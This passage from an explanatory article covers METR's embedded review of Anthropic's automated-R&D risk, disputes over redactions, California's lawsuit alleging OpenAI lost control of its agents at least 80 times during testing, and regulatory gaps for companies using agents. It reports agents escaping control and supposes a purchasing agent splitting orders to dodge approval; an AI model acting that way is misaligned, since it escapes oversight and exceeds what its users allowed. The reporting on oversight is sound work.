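Anthropic had already disclosed Model 2. METR's report also revealed two more hidden models, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training had finished by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

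METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Because METR had seen a private version of the risk report, it could challenge Anthropic's judgment in a way readers of the public version could not.

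Those readers can't do much to check METR's conclusions, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to progress faster. This is a serious argument if METR is right that faster progress is dangerous, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted text it applies to.

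McCandlish said this review was separate from the embedded team's work. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from it, but the newer October terms let Anthropic redact only narrow categories. The November report therefore doesn't show how much METR will be able to publish under those terms.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Kwon and Casper make a similar comparison with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data. But the law requires inspectors in both of those industries, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

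### California's lawsuit

A court can examine a company's conduct without the company's invitation. On November 16, the same day that OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. Because the case is not based on SB 53's reporting rules, the state does not have to show that the Hugging Face breach was a reportable incident.

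Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has publicly disclosed or outside researchers have found. No court has tested the allegation, and the count depends on what "losing control" means. Reuters' source put the number of incidents at roughly two dozen in mid-September, when OpenAI was still searching its records.

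If the count is accurate, the state obtained a number by asking that had not become public through the disclosure laws or OpenAI's voluntary reports, but it learned little else. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. The complaint says OpenAI's response included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

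OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and made an extensive effort to investigate and disclose what its agents did. It also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

The lawsuit could give the state more information than a summary every three months. In a California civil case, each side can demand relevant documents, require written answers under oath and question witnesses. If OpenAI refused, a judge could order it to comply and penalize it for disobeying. The state could ask for the agents' logs, the alerts that staff received and the messages in which staff decided to resume testing. Those messages could include the internal Slack conversations that the November assessors can't read.

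The public might still see little of this. A judge can restrict who sees trade secrets, and documents the two sides exchange usually become public only if someone files them with the court or uses them at trial. A settlement could end the case before that happens.

Besides information, the state has asked for financial penalties and an order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models, TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports. SB 53 gives officials no comparable way to act on a worrying summary. According to Transformer, the state's adviser could warn the attorney general, but even the governor could not order the company to change course.

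### Companies that only use the models

Almost none of this applies to ordinary businesses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, and their duties on internal use cover how those developers use their own models. A manufacturer that buys an agent to order parts does not have to give California or New York a summary of what the agent does. The EU AI Act puts duties on organizations that use high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, but a purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

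OpenAI's four assessors will examine OpenAI's models, training and tests, but not its customers' systems. METR's team at Anthropic can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, but even that access may not show whether the manufacturer's agent splits orders to avoid needing approval.
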